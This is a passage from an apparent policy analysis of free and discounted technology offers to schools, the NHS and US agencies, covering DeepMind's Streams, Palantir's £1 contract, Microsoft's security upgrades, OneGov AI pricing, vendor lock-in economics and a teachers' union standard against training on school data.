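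ZapMe! required at least four hours of use a day because it earned money from that use. Anthropic, which pays for the computing, limits how much teachers can use Claude. If an AI company ever required a school to meet a minimum level of use, the school should ask who was paying for that use.

The risk of withdrawal applies much more directly to free AI tools. Channel One and ZapMe! could keep supplying schools only while advertisers paid. Free AI accounts depend on investors, other customers or the hope of later sales, and any of these can also disappear. If an AI company closed a free account, the school would keep its saved lesson plans but lose the assistant, leaving it with even less than a school that had received a television.

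Language models also make the misuse of data harder to reverse. ZapMe! collected simple facts such as age and sex, and Google stopped scanning email in 2014 by changing its software, which largely ended the future harm. If Google had trained a language model on those messages, changing the software would not have been enough. The FTC's requirement that Edmodo delete its models is therefore more relevant to AI companies than the financial penalty, which Edmodo never paid.

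A pupil's writing also reveals more than ZapMe!'s audience data did. An advertiser could learn that a 14-year-old girl at a school in a certain zip code had looked at a page, but not that her parents were divorcing or how she responded to criticism. Current school contracts forbid most training on pupils' writing, but Google's promise about advertisements shows how a company can keep its word about the part of a practice that users see while continuing the rest.

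How each practice ended is also a reason to worry about AI training. Parents could see what Channel One and ZapMe! put on the screen, and inBloom announced its plans at a public launch, so opponents knew what to object to. Google's scanning and Edmodo's misuse of data were much harder to see from a classroom. A court filing exposed the scanning, and the FTC had to investigate Edmodo.

Training on pupils' essays would be at least as hard to notice. The assistant would give the same comments whether or not the company later trained on the essays, and a teacher who found the model slightly better the next year could not tell why it had improved. Parents are therefore unlikely to discover a broken promise unless an employee, an auditor, a court or a regulator looks at the company's training records.

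## What became of earlier free offers to governments and hospitals

Hospitals and government agencies have also accepted free technology, and they hold records that companies could hardly get elsewhere. DeepMind, Google's AI company, gave a London hospital trust a free app and received the records of 1.6 million patients. Palantir, an American data company, charged England's National Health Service (NHS) £1 for software during the pandemic and later won a contract worth up to £330 million. Microsoft gave US agencies free security upgrades, and many agencies then paid to keep them.

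### DeepMind's app at the Royal Free

In July 2015, doctors from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals, approached DeepMind about developing software. The result was Streams, a phone app that warned staff about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function linked to 40,000 deaths a year in the UK.

Streams relied on a formula that the NHS had published in 2014. The formula compares a patient's latest blood test for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, with earlier results. If the level had doubled from 80 to 160 micromoles per litre, for example, Streams would alert a doctor and show the patient's history.

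The trust gave DeepMind far more data than the kidney injury app required. According to Powles and Hodson's *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), the data covered every admission, discharge and transfer over more than five years, including patients who had never had the blood test. The trust estimated that kidney injury affected just over one in six in-patients. DeepMind and the trust argued that they didn't need explicit consent because any patient might develop the condition, so the app was part of every patient's direct care. Powles and Hodson reply that the same argument would justify DeepMind holding the records of every patient in the NHS.

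The Royal Free could use the app for free unless DeepMind's support exceeded £15,000 a month, and it had paid no fees by mid-2017, according to The Irish Times' *UK health authority broke law in giving patient data to Google DeepMind*. The trust therefore got at most £180,000 of free support a year, or about 11p for each patient whose records it supplied, not counting what DeepMind spent on building the app. The original agreement, signed in September 2015, didn't mention payment by either side.

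That agreement also gave DeepMind much more freedom than the public announcement suggested. The company could build tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and no clause restricted its use of AI. Four months later, a non-binding memorandum set out the two sides' plans for a much wider partnership. Powles and Hodson report that DeepMind wanted a place to test products, advice on what to build and, above all, data for machine learning research.

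In July 2017 Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. The trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in a test, according to the press release in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). According to Inside Privacy, the trust also had not shown that it needed to supply 1.6 million records, and its agreement with DeepMind did too little to limit the data and its uses.

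The Commissioner ruled against the hospital trust because she considered it the controller and DeepMind its processor. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind was a joint controller because it decided how to handle the data, using expertise the trust lacked. The Commissioner imposed no fine and let Streams keep using the data while the trust corrected the problems, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. She also required the trust to commission an audit, which concluded that neither party had acted unlawfully, according to *The Ethical Digital Surgeon*. The audit carries less weight than the regulator's finding because the trust commissioned it.

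### What DeepMind did with the records and the app

There is no public evidence that DeepMind trained AI on the Royal Free's records, though people often assume it did. The formula needed no training, and DeepMind said the app used no AI. The company also didn't have the research approval it would have needed to train AI on the records. In 2019 it published an AI model that could predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, but it had trained the model on the records of about 700,000 American veterans.

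People still had reason to suspect that DeepMind wanted the records for AI. The agreement allowed this use, the memorandum listed it as an aim, and no outsider had examined what happened on DeepMind's servers. Two of the company's leaders, Suleyman and King, wrote in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* (2017) that they had designed Streams to be ready for "AI-powered clinical alerts". They also admitted that DeepMind should have told the public about the work when it began.

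Moorfields Eye Hospital is a better example of NHS data being used to train AI. It gave DeepMind a million anonymised eye scans for research into detecting disease, and this time DeepMind obtained research approval and announced its purpose. The company would keep any algorithms it developed. Powles and Hodson regard the chance to train on the scans as what DeepMind gained from the deal, and criticise the lack of published terms on what the NHS would get in return.

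DeepMind had repeatedly promised that the Royal Free's data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". In 2018 it announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the app became a Google product the following year. This made the promise much less reassuring, even though it did not require Google to link patients' records to their Google accounts. In 2021 Google decided to shut down Streams, which nurses at the Royal Free had said saved them up to two hours a day.

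### Palantir's £1 contract

Palantir's Foundry software combines records from systems that store them differently. For example, one hospital may list an empty bed as "vacant" and another as "available", and Foundry can apply a rule that counts both as free. In March 2020 the NHS needed to combine records in this way to track hospital capacity and the spread of Covid-19.

Palantir was already interested in the NHS. In January 2020, NHS experts and the chair of NHS England, which runs the service, saw a demonstration of Palantir's software in San Francisco, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021). A report of the meeting described Palantir's Foundry software as a product for the British healthcare market.

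Louis Mosley, who leads Palantir in Britain, told MPs that the company had offered its help free because of the Covid-19 emergency, and charged £1 only so that the NHS could put the contract through its payment system. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he called the deal "a three-month trial, in effect" and compared it to a magazine subscription with free early issues. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected that smaller companies can't afford to give their services away. Not every supplier worked for free during the emergency. The NHS paid the AI company Faculty more than £1 million for its work on the same project, according to Computing's *NHS data contract gives Palantir access to medical records of Covid-19 patients*.

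According to openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech*, the government published its contracts with the technology companies only hours before a news site was due to sue for them. Campaigners said the original terms would have let companies build data models from the work. The government said it had amended the contracts to address such concerns, but did not publish the new versions at the same time. It is therefore unclear exactly what rights the companies had in the first weeks.

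In December 2020, nine months after the £1 deal, Palantir began a two-year contract worth £23 million. The NHS bought the service through a government purchasing framework that did not require a tender, according to Digital Health's *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020). The news site openDemocracy sued over the new contract in February 2021, and a month later the government promised not to extend Palantir's role beyond Covid-19 without consulting the public, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *openDemocracy sues UK govt. over secretive £23m NHS data deal with Palantir*.

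NHS England kept using Foundry while it held a competition for a permanent system, the Federated Data Platform. A group led by Palantir won the contract in November 2023. It is worth up to £330 million over seven years, or about £47 million a year, roughly four times the annual value of the 2020 contract. NHS England says several assessors scored the bids against clear criteria, so the £1 deal did not lead automatically to the new contract. But Palantir had already been running Foundry for the NHS for more than three years when it won.

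### What Palantir gained without the data

NHS England's *Contract explainer* says that the 2023 contract bars Palantir from selling NHS data, even if anonymised, or using it to develop new products, for example by training an AI model. NHS England owns the common data model, the set of definitions that makes hospitals' records consistent, and Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry. Mosley told MPs that Palantir earns money only from licences and support.

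Palantir gained paying work, a prominent customer, and staff across the NHS who know how to use its software. By the time openDemocracy published *‘Spy tech’ firm Palantir made £22m profit after NHS data deal*, the company had won more than £46 million in British public contracts since the start of 2020. Foundry's connections to hospital systems are also valuable. Mosley said the NHS could move its data and the rules for processing it to another platform, but conceded that it would have to replace those connections.

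Matt Hennessy, who runs data and analytics for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault from which a hospital can take its valuables, but not all the tools it used to make them. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he agreed that organisations with little technology of their own were most at risk of lock-in. These organisations also seemed to be getting the most from the platform. Greater Manchester had reduced the risk by building its own system from parts it could replace separately.

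Mosley considered the technical risk of lock-in "extremely low". He pointed out that the Cabinet Office had used Foundry to track goods crossing the border and moved its data elsewhere when the contract ended. Martin Wrigley, an MP on the committee, had heard that Palantir resisted that shutdown. Even if the move went as smoothly as Mosley said, one department's system is a poor guide to a platform that 168 hospital trusts have joined.

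The contract's first three years run until March 2027, and two parliamentary committees recommended that the government end the contract then, as Powell explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026). In November 2026 ministers instead extended it to 2029. The health minister James Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid being "locked into any single technology", according to Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026).

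A government review reportedly found that replacing Palantir within four months was impractical. Tom Hegarty of the campaign group Foxglove called this "nonsense" in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (2026), because the contract requires the company to provide support for up to 24 months after termination. If that support had started in March 2027, it could have kept Foundry running until March 2029, when the extension also ends. Ending the contract would have committed the NHS to leaving, whereas the extension still allows two further one-year renewals.

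The NHS may need one of those renewals. Frith expects the next competition to begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. If it starts in July, it will finish in about January 2029, leaving two months to install a new system before the extension ends. If it starts in December, it won't finish until about June 2029.

### Microsoft's free security upgrades

In late 2020 US authorities discovered that Russian hackers had broken into federal agencies, partly through a flaw in a Microsoft product. Many agencies had Microsoft's G3 licence, which lacked the advanced security tools in the more expensive G5. The White House wanted those tools included in existing licences. Microsoft would not give the tools away permanently, but in 2021 it offered them to agencies free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them.

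ProPublica described how the offer worked in a 2024 investigation based on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees. An earlier free trial of one security tool had attracted few users, so this time Microsoft sent consultants into agencies to set up the software and train staff. Former salespeople said this would make the upgrades "sticky". A Microsoft vice-president asked his staff to forecast which customers would pay for G5 after the free period ended.

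The G5's list price was nearly 60% higher than the G3's, and agencies had resisted upgrading for years. A free year could change their minds. Suppose an agency pays $100 per employee for G3 and $40 for other companies' security tools, and G5 would replace both for $160. Upgrading would cost $20 more per employee. During the free year the agency cancels the other tools, and returning to them would mean installing them again and retraining staff. If that costs more than $20 per employee, keeping G5 is cheaper in the first year after the trial, even though the agency would not have bought it before.

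According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for G5 in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did too. Microsoft also expected the upgrades to increase agencies' use of Azure, its cloud service, which charges for storage and computing.

Competitors lost business as a result. Microsoft's salespeople told agencies to save money by dropping security products that G5 made redundant, a plan they called the "take-out" strategy. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said a typical upgrade could displace half a dozen suppliers. He has an interest in the dispute because he now works for Trellix, one of the competitors that say they lost federal customers.

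Microsoft replied that the administration had urgently asked for help and that the company bore a significant cost with no guarantee of later sales. It said agencies were free to choose other suppliers and kept the upgrades because the products worked well. John Sherman, then the Defense Department's chief information officer, also defended the decision. The department said it had tested several companies' products but wouldn't say which ones, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the comparison was.

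Microsoft and the agencies signed waivers of payment for the consultants' work, as federal law requires for free services. Microsoft treated the software as "a 100% discount" on the agencies' existing contracts. GSA used a similar method in 2025, when it added the $1 ChatGPT price to an existing contract. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the free upgrades might have broken the rule against gifts from contractors, though he knew of no case that had applied it this way.

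The Federal Trade Commission later opened an investigation into whether Microsoft's bundling had broken competition law, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* (2024). Microsoft denied wrongdoing.

The upgrades also made it easier for Microsoft to sell AI later. Its free Copilot offer in 2025 was open only to agencies with a G5 licence, so agencies that had upgraded after the security trial already qualified.

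### Whether "data acquisition" is the right name

| Offer | First price | Limits on the company's use of data | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams (DeepMind) | Free below £15,000 of support a month | Broad purposes, with no restriction on AI | More hospital customers, then closure |
| Covid data store (Palantir) | £1 | Disputed in 2020; product development and AI training banned in 2023 | £23 million contract, then one worth up to £330 million |
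| G5 security upgrades (Microsoft) | Free for up to a year | Not at issue in ProPublica's account | Paid G5 licences and, as Microsoft hoped, more use of Azure |

"Data acquisition" fits DeepMind best, because the company wanted data for research and tested its product on the Royal Free's records. Even without training an AI, it benefited from the data by gaining a tested app, which it later supplied to other hospitals. The tests also served the Royal Free, however, and the Commissioner found that DeepMind had acted on the Royal Free's instructions. DeepMind also wanted a position in the market. By September 2016 its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman was talking about helping to "organize and run" the NHS.

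The sums involved don't rule out a data motive for Palantir. Its £330 million contract comes to less than £6 for each person in England, and some companies might pay far more than that for complete medical histories. Palantir took the contract even though it banned the company from using the data for its own products, which is stronger evidence against a data motive. That contract came three years after the £1 deal, so it can't prove what the company wanted in 2020, but the licence payments alone are enough to explain the £1 price.

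Microsoft's former employees talked about subscriptions, Azure and the removal of competitors. None of those aims depended on reading agencies' files.

In these cases, companies more often sought to position themselves for later sales than to collect data. That can harm a public body even if the company never misuses a record. A ban on training would have protected the Royal Free's patients, but it would not have helped an agency that had cancelled its other security tools. Critics who describe every free offer as a way to get data may therefore lead officials to negotiate hard over privacy and neglect the cost of leaving the supplier.

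### What each buyer could have written into its first contract

The Royal Free could have limited DeepMind to the records of patients who had taken the blood test. Powles and Hodson suggest that DeepMind could have waited for that test before requesting a patient's history. The trust could also have named kidney alerts as the only permitted purpose, required a separate agreement for any use of AI, and written DeepMind's promise about Google products into the contract. These demands were realistic, since Suleyman and King say the two sides signed a "far more comprehensive contract" in 2016.

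NHS England had little time to negotiate in March 2020, but it could have added a clause requiring open competition before any paid contract. The nine months before the £23 million deal were probably long enough to compare suppliers for at least part of the work. A second clause could have required Palantir to document the connections it built, so that another company could replace them. NHS England secured exit terms in 2023, but by then it had relied on Foundry for more than three years.

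A clause fixing the later price would have helped US agencies less, because Microsoft's prices were already known. They needed a way to refuse the upgrade when the free year ended. An agency could have limited the trial to a few offices, kept its other security tools running there for comparison, and required Microsoft to pay to restore the old setup if the agency decided not to buy. Microsoft might have rejected that last condition. The agency could have kept its other tools without Microsoft's consent, but it would have had to pay for them during the free year.

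## How free use turns into dependence

Many agencies that accepted Microsoft's free security upgrades later paid for them, probably in part because going back to their old tools would have been expensive. An AI assistant takes much less work to install, but it can still be hard to leave. A teacher who has kept a year of lesson plans and templates in a free Claude account would have to move or rebuild them if she switched.

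Switching costs are the money, time and disruption involved in moving to another supplier. A buyer is locked in when these costs keep it with a supplier it would otherwise leave. An agency that renews ChatGPT because it is the best product available isn't locked in, but an outsider who sees only the renewal can't tell why the agency renewed.

### What stops a user from leaving

Technical lock-in comes from what customers store or build in a product. In a year of free use, a caseworker might save 40 projects, each with its own files and conversations. The assistant's memory, which carries facts from one conversation to the next, might hold her preferred way of writing to claimants. Her office might also have built a custom assistant, with its own instructions and reference documents, to check forms. Staff adjust their prompts to suit one model, and the IT department connects the product to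 single sign-on so that people can open it with their work login.

Contractual lock-in comes from the terms of purchase. In August 2026, GSA's catalogue listed a free first year of Copilot together with 70% off the upgrade from Microsoft's G3 licence to the G5. An agency that upgrades to get Copilot also takes on a more expensive licence for its other Microsoft software, and dropping Copilot later wouldn't reverse the upgrade. Cloud companies may also charge egress fees for moving data out of their systems. GSA got Microsoft to waive these fees and Google to halve some of them.

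Behavioural lock-in comes from habit. After a year, staff know which questions their AI assistant answers badly and which colleague to ask for help with it, and they would have to learn this again with another product.

An office can also lose the skill to do the work itself. If a benefits office has used an assistant to summarise medical evidence for three years, its experienced staff could still do the job by hand, but people hired since then may never have learned how. The office then depends on AI assistants in general rather than on one vendor. This dependence has little effect on the price while several companies compete, but it would matter a lot if a budget cut or a security order removed all the assistants.

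Vendors often answer worries about lock-in by letting customers export their data. An export helps with only some of these problems.

| What keeps the user | Kind of lock-in | What an export of data achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Stored projects | Technical | Recovers files and conversations, which someone must then reorganise |
| Memory | Technical | Recovers the stored facts, if the vendor includes them |
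| Custom assistants | Technical | Recovers instructions and documents, but not links to other systems |
| Prompts tuned to one model | Technical | Recovers the wording, which may work less well elsewhere |
| Single sign-on | Technical | Nothing, since IT staff must connect the new product |
| Licence bundles and long commitments | Contractual | Nothing |
| Staff habits | Behavioural | Nothing |
| Lost in-house skill | Loss of skill | Nothing |

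Even with a perfect export, an agency that changes AI vendors gets a different model. Carvao points out that this may change what the system detects, downplays or misses. An agency that uses an assistant to summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed rule, for example, should test the new model on old comments before relying on it, which adds to the work of switching.

### How a switching cost can pay for a free year

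Economists have studied introductory offers of this kind for decades. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) is a short survey of the subject, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer 2006) is a much longer one. The basic model has two periods. In the first, vendors compete for customers who can choose freely. In the second, customers must pay a switching cost to leave the vendor they chose.

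Suppose leaving costs s dollars per user and the second contract runs for T months. If a rival offers an equally good product, the incumbent can charge up to s/T dollars more per user each month than the rival before switching would save the customer money. If leaving costs $120 per user and the contract runs for 24 months, that is $5 a month.

The limit is lower if the rival has a better product. If the agency values the rival's assistant at $2 a month more, the incumbent can charge only $3 a month extra. If both charge the same price, the agency will stay with the worse product, because switching would cost $120 and gain it only $48 in value over 24 months. Lock-in can therefore harm the agency even when the vendor never raises its price.

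In the first period, each vendor knows that a new customer may later bring in an extra $120. Vendors competing for that customer have a reason to offer some of this money in advance as a discount, and strong competition can push the discount up to the full amount. The $120 would cover the $96 cost of a free year in the earlier examples and leave $24 for staff training or help with installation.

The next table shows what the customer pays per user over three years, assuming that a competitive price just covers the vendor's $8 monthly cost.

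| Case | First 12 months | Next 24 months | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | $8 a month | $8 a month | $288 |
| Switching cost, no opening discount | $8 a month | $13 a month | $408 |
| Switching cost, free first year | $0 | $13 a month | $312 |
| Switching cost, full $120 returned in advance | Free, plus $24 of training | $13 a month | $288 |

In the last case, the customer loses nothing overall. Farrell and Klemperer accept that this kind of competition can adequately replace ordinary competition and may even be fiercer. But they think firms probably make their products incompatible too often, because incompatibility can be more profitable, especially for dominant firms, even when it is inefficient. They therefore favour policies that encourage compatibility.

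A vendor that expects some customers to leave anyway will offer less. If 60% of users renew, the expected premium falls to $72 per original user, which doesn't cover a $96 free year, so the vendor would also need an ordinary profit on the renewed contract or some other benefit.

### When one office takes the discount and another pays

The discount makes up for the later premium only if the same buyer gets both. A private company can weigh them against each other because both affect its profits. In government, one office often gets the discount and another pays the premium in a later year.

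For an agency with 50,000 users, a free first year saves $4.8 million compared with the competitive price, but the $5 premium then costs $6 million over the next two years. The chief information officer who accepted the offer can report the saving straight away, while programme offices may have to find the extra money later, perhaps under a different chief information officer. Congress generally funds agencies a year at a time, so the agency usually can't set the early saving aside to pay the later bills.

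OneGov separates these roles further, since GSA negotiates the prices and announces the savings while each agency pays for its own use. An official who turned down a $1 offer would also have to justify it by citing a higher price that no vendor had yet charged.

A teacher can choose a free AI assistant by herself, but her district would probably have to pay if the vendor later began charging. She has little reason to consider the district's future budget, and the district may not learn that hundreds of its teachers rely on the product until the vendor announces a price.

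### Tillipman's case against the OneGov prices

Jessica Tillipman uses similar reasoning to warn that agencies will lose their bargaining power. In her March 2026 paper, she argues that they fit a cheap assistant into their work, form habits around it and let their own capacity shrink. According to FedScoop, she wrote that the difficulties of switching include "the disruption of unwinding months of institutional dependency".

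She supports this with economic theory, the federal rule on buying-in and resellers' published prices, which suggest that prices can rise sharply after a promotion. She also found that most vendors had not disclosed their renewal terms. FedScoop found much the same in August 2026. The reseller's page for ChatGPT said that subscriptions would not renew automatically and that the price would depend on the number of users, while the page for Claude gave only the date when access would end.

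This is good evidence that agencies started using the tools without knowing the later price, but not of how hard they would find it to leave. Tillipman said in a webinar that the deals may not create traditional technical lock-in to a single product, but that behavioural lock-in already existed. For example, she said she would "weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects in it. A good export would save most of those projects, so her example is partly one of technical lock-in.

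GSA's count of employees with access rose from about 3.4 million in May 2026 to 3.5 million in September. This is weak evidence of dependence, because employees who never open an assistant don't form a habit of using it. Growth in use is better evidence. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that weekly users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and October, and that use across civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. The company gives no starting figures, so use may have grown from a very low base.

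### The 2026 renewals

The first three large offers to reach their end dates give an early test of Tillipman's prediction.

| Vendor | End of the old offer | Public news of what would follow | Current terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | 20 days before | 50% off usage for 27 months, to 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | 31 October 2026, after a one-month extension | 4 days before | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
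| Google | 15 November 2026, after an earlier extension | 2 days after | Old $0.47 price until 28 February 2027 |

For agencies that use ChatGPT or Claude heavily, the increase could be very large. Suppose each of an agency's 50,000 employees uses $10 of ChatGPT a month at list prices. At half price, the agency would pay $3 million a year, up from one dollar.

That doesn't prove lock-in, because a new customer with the same use would pay the same price. Many of the state and local governments that get the same discounts never had the $1 offer, so they had no habits for a vendor to exploit. In the two-period model, the vendor profits in the second period by charging existing customers more than a rival would. A vendor that must offer everyone the same price can't do this without deterring new customers.

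OpenAI still has many public employees to win over. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that the new agreement makes about 23 million public employees eligible for ChatGPT, while just over a million had access before. The temptation to raise prices will grow once most of them have chosen an assistant, which could be about when the discounts end.

The agreement gives agencies some protection until then. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that compares GSA's documents, lists a most-favoured pricing term. Such a term would normally stop OpenAI from charging federal agencies more than comparable customers, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from raising the list price for everyone, and the agencies' discount is calculated from that price.

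The timing of the announcements supports Tillipman better than the prices do. An agency can't compare suppliers, test a new one and move its staff in four days. Will reports that the Gemini deal lapsed on Sunday 15 November and that GSA updated its website on the Tuesday, so on the Monday the public catalogue listed no current price for Gemini. GSA may have told agencies more in private. If it didn't, those using Gemini had little choice but to stay and wait, even if their data would have been easy to move.

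### What GSA compares its savings with

GSA says its AI agreements have saved $1.4 billion, five-sixths of all the savings it claims for OneGov. But it doesn't give its estimate of what agencies would have paid without those agreements.

GSA's catalogue gives most discounts as a percentage off list or standard prices, so the agency may have used list prices as the baseline for AI too. But at ChatGPT's usual fee of $15 a month, licences for 3.5 million people would cost only $630 million a year. GSA therefore probably counted usage charges, more expensive products or several products for the same person.

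The saving is much smaller under other reasonable baselines. The next table starts from the claimed saving of $400 per employee. Its 30% and 5% figures are assumptions.

| Who would have had a $400 licence without the offer | Number of employees | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access | 3.5 million | $1.4 billion |
| Only people who use the tools (30%) | 1.05 million | $420 million |
| Only people their agency would have paid for (5%) | 175,000 | $70 million |

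The last baseline is the right one for money saved, because an agency saves nothing on a licence it would never have bought. Employees in the other 95% may still benefit from the tools, but GSA's figure doesn't measure the value of their work with AI.

GSA's total may leave out savings from contracts that agencies negotiated themselves. Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* cites the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services as an agency that negotiated discounts beyond OneGov. Such savings could be real, but they would have to be very large to make up for counting licences in the baseline that nobody would have bought.

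Anthropic's announcement of the new discounts gives an estimated saving of $1 billion for the government. If that is 40% of the list price, customers would use $2.5 billion of Claude and pay $1.5 billion for it. With a percentage discount, an agency that doubles its use doubles both its spending and its reported saving. The estimate also shows how much a vendor might hope to earn after charging $1 for a year, even if it doesn't train on any government files.

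### When agencies had to give up Claude

President Trump's February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's technology forced many agencies to leave a supplier. Within three days, the Departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services had told staff to stop using Claude, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026).

The State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in its internal chatbot, StateChat, and asked staff who had built custom assistants on Claude to move them by 6 March, a week after the order (Nextgov/FCW, *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, 2026). The switch was easier for the health department, whose staff could still use ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini (Washington Technology, *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive*, 2026).

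These moves suggest that an agency can replace a general chatbot fairly easily, at least when it has another one ready. State also ran its own chatbot, so it could change the model without moving staff to an unfamiliar product. But it accepted a model whose training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than the previous model's.

The Pentagon found it much harder to stop using Claude. It had six months to phase the model out, but users warned that replacing it could take 18 months (Capacity, *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified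 settings until shortly before the dispute. A Pentagon official was alarmed at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Fortune, 2026).

The Pentagon depended on Claude because people had built it into military work and no other model had the same clearance. A $1 offer didn't cause this dependence, since Anthropic had won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, a month before the OneGov promotion. An agency that pays full price can become dependent in the same way.

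Reluctance to leave isn't always a sign of lock-in. Some military users delayed switching away from Claude and others prepared to return to it, according to Air Force Times (2026), but they also thought Claude was better than the alternatives. The health department later gave Anthropic an award without competition, which Wilkinson cites as a sign of good relations between the company and civilian officials. The department may have gone back because Claude suited the work best, or because its staff had never fully adjusted to anything else.

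### Rival vendors, no minimum spend and falling prices

GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in. In its published answers to buyers' questions, it notes that agencies choose their own products and must still follow the usual competition rules when placing orders. But GSA has also drafted an AI contract clause intended partly to guarantee portability and prevent vendor lock-in, as Tillipman describes in Lawfare, which suggests that it sees some risk.

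Competition reduces the risk of dependence. In August 2026 the catalogue listed assistants from six vendors. The health department's experience suggests that staff who regularly use two of them can move work from one to the other with little trouble. The benefit is much smaller if an agency can order all six but its staff all use ChatGPT.

The new pricing makes it cheaper to keep a second assistant. At $15 per user per month, spare licences for 50,000 people would cost $9 million a year even if nobody used them. OpenAI now charges no licence fee, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum spend. An agency can therefore keep both companies' assistants available and pay only for what its staff use. This removes most of the contractual lock-in but does not change staff habits.

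Falling prices are another reason to expect less harm from lock-in. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $8 a month now would cost about 62 cents in a year and 5 cents in two.

An incumbent that could charge $5 more than its rivals would then have to keep its price below $5.62 after a year. The locked-in agency would pay less than the original $8, but 89% of its bill would be the premium for staying. Cheaper AI lowers the agency's bill without removing the incumbent's advantage. It also makes lock-in more wasteful, because the agency misses out on more of the fall in prices.

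Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of ability, but agencies' needs keep changing. If civilian agencies' use of Claude grows another 20-fold while the cost of each task falls 13-fold, their total cost will rise by about 54%. It could rise more if staff move to newer models for longer jobs, or if Anthropic doesn't pass on all of the savings. Wilkinson also cites the analyst firm Gartner's warning that usage-based bills are hard to predict because vendors don't explain clearly how they count and charge for tokens.

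### The figures that would settle the question

To test Tillipman's argument, researchers would need each agency's monthly spending on each assistant, along with the number of active users and the amount of use. They would need the usage data because the total bill can rise when staff do more with the tool. By comparing the price of similar tasks, they could see whether agencies that took the $1 offer now pay more than states that joined later.

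They would also need to know how often agencies switch vendors. If a rival offers an equally good assistant for a third less and most agencies move much of their work to it within a few months, they aren't locked in. If almost none do, Tillipman is probably right, even if no vendor has yet raised its price.

The State, Treasury and health departments could estimate the switching cost directly from the March 2026 switch by adding up the hours their staff spent rebuilding custom assistants, rewriting prompts and testing the new models. At $60 an hour, a cost of $120 per user would mean two hours of work each. The departments could also report how many people went back to Claude once they were allowed to, and how many had found the replacement good enough.

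GSA may soon receive some of this information. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI must give GSA data on use and savings, and the two will review progress after a year, around October 2027. The data will cover only OpenAI, which benefits from reporting large savings, so GSA should check it against agencies' own invoices. If GSA published the results by the end of 2027, agencies would have about a year to compare suppliers before the ChatGPT discount ends.

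## The terms public buyers should demand

A school or agency has the most bargaining power before its staff start using a free assistant, because it can still say no without disrupting anyone's work. Many school districts can't afford lawyers to negotiate the terms, so unions and groups of schools have begun to do it for them.

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members, got the broadest ban on model training. The ban is in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), or the AFT standard. The union founded the academy, a training centre for teachers, with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft signed the standard on 7 September 2026. Anthropic's agreement took effect on 10 November, according to Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026).

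### What Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to

The standard defines training as any use of data to change a model's weights, parameters or behaviour, and it also forbids companies from testing models on schools' data. A company could not use a stored essay to check whether its next model gives better comments. On a plain reading, it also could not use pupils' chats to rewrite its AI tutor's instructions.

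The ban covers teachers' material as well as pupils', including anything a teacher generates while using the product. That should include a thumbs-down on an answer. The ban also applies to de-identified data and to synthetic data made from real exchanges, and it continues indefinitely after the contract ends. The companies' ordinary terms don't settle most of these points.

The one exception is for safety and security. If a filter wrongly blocks a pupil's essay about her parents' divorce, engineers may use the essay to correct the filter, but not to improve the assistant's comments on writing. They may process only the data they need, and the company must prove that it stayed within the exception. If the academy asks, a senior company officer must confirm in writing each year that nothing learned from safety data has gone into another model or product.

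Under the standard, schools can export their data free at any time, in formats such as CSV or PDF, and for at least 30 days after the agreement ends. When a school asks for deletion, the company has up to 180 days to remove the data from its active systems. This is slow, since Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026) already commits the company to deleting data within 30 days of the end of a contract. The standard does not override stronger protections.

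A district can enforce these promises itself once they are part of its contract. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, offers them to every US district from 1 November 2026. Districts don't need to renegotiate or renew their contracts, but they do have to opt in. Fortune (2026) also describes the standard as enforceable only once a district's Microsoft agreement includes it.

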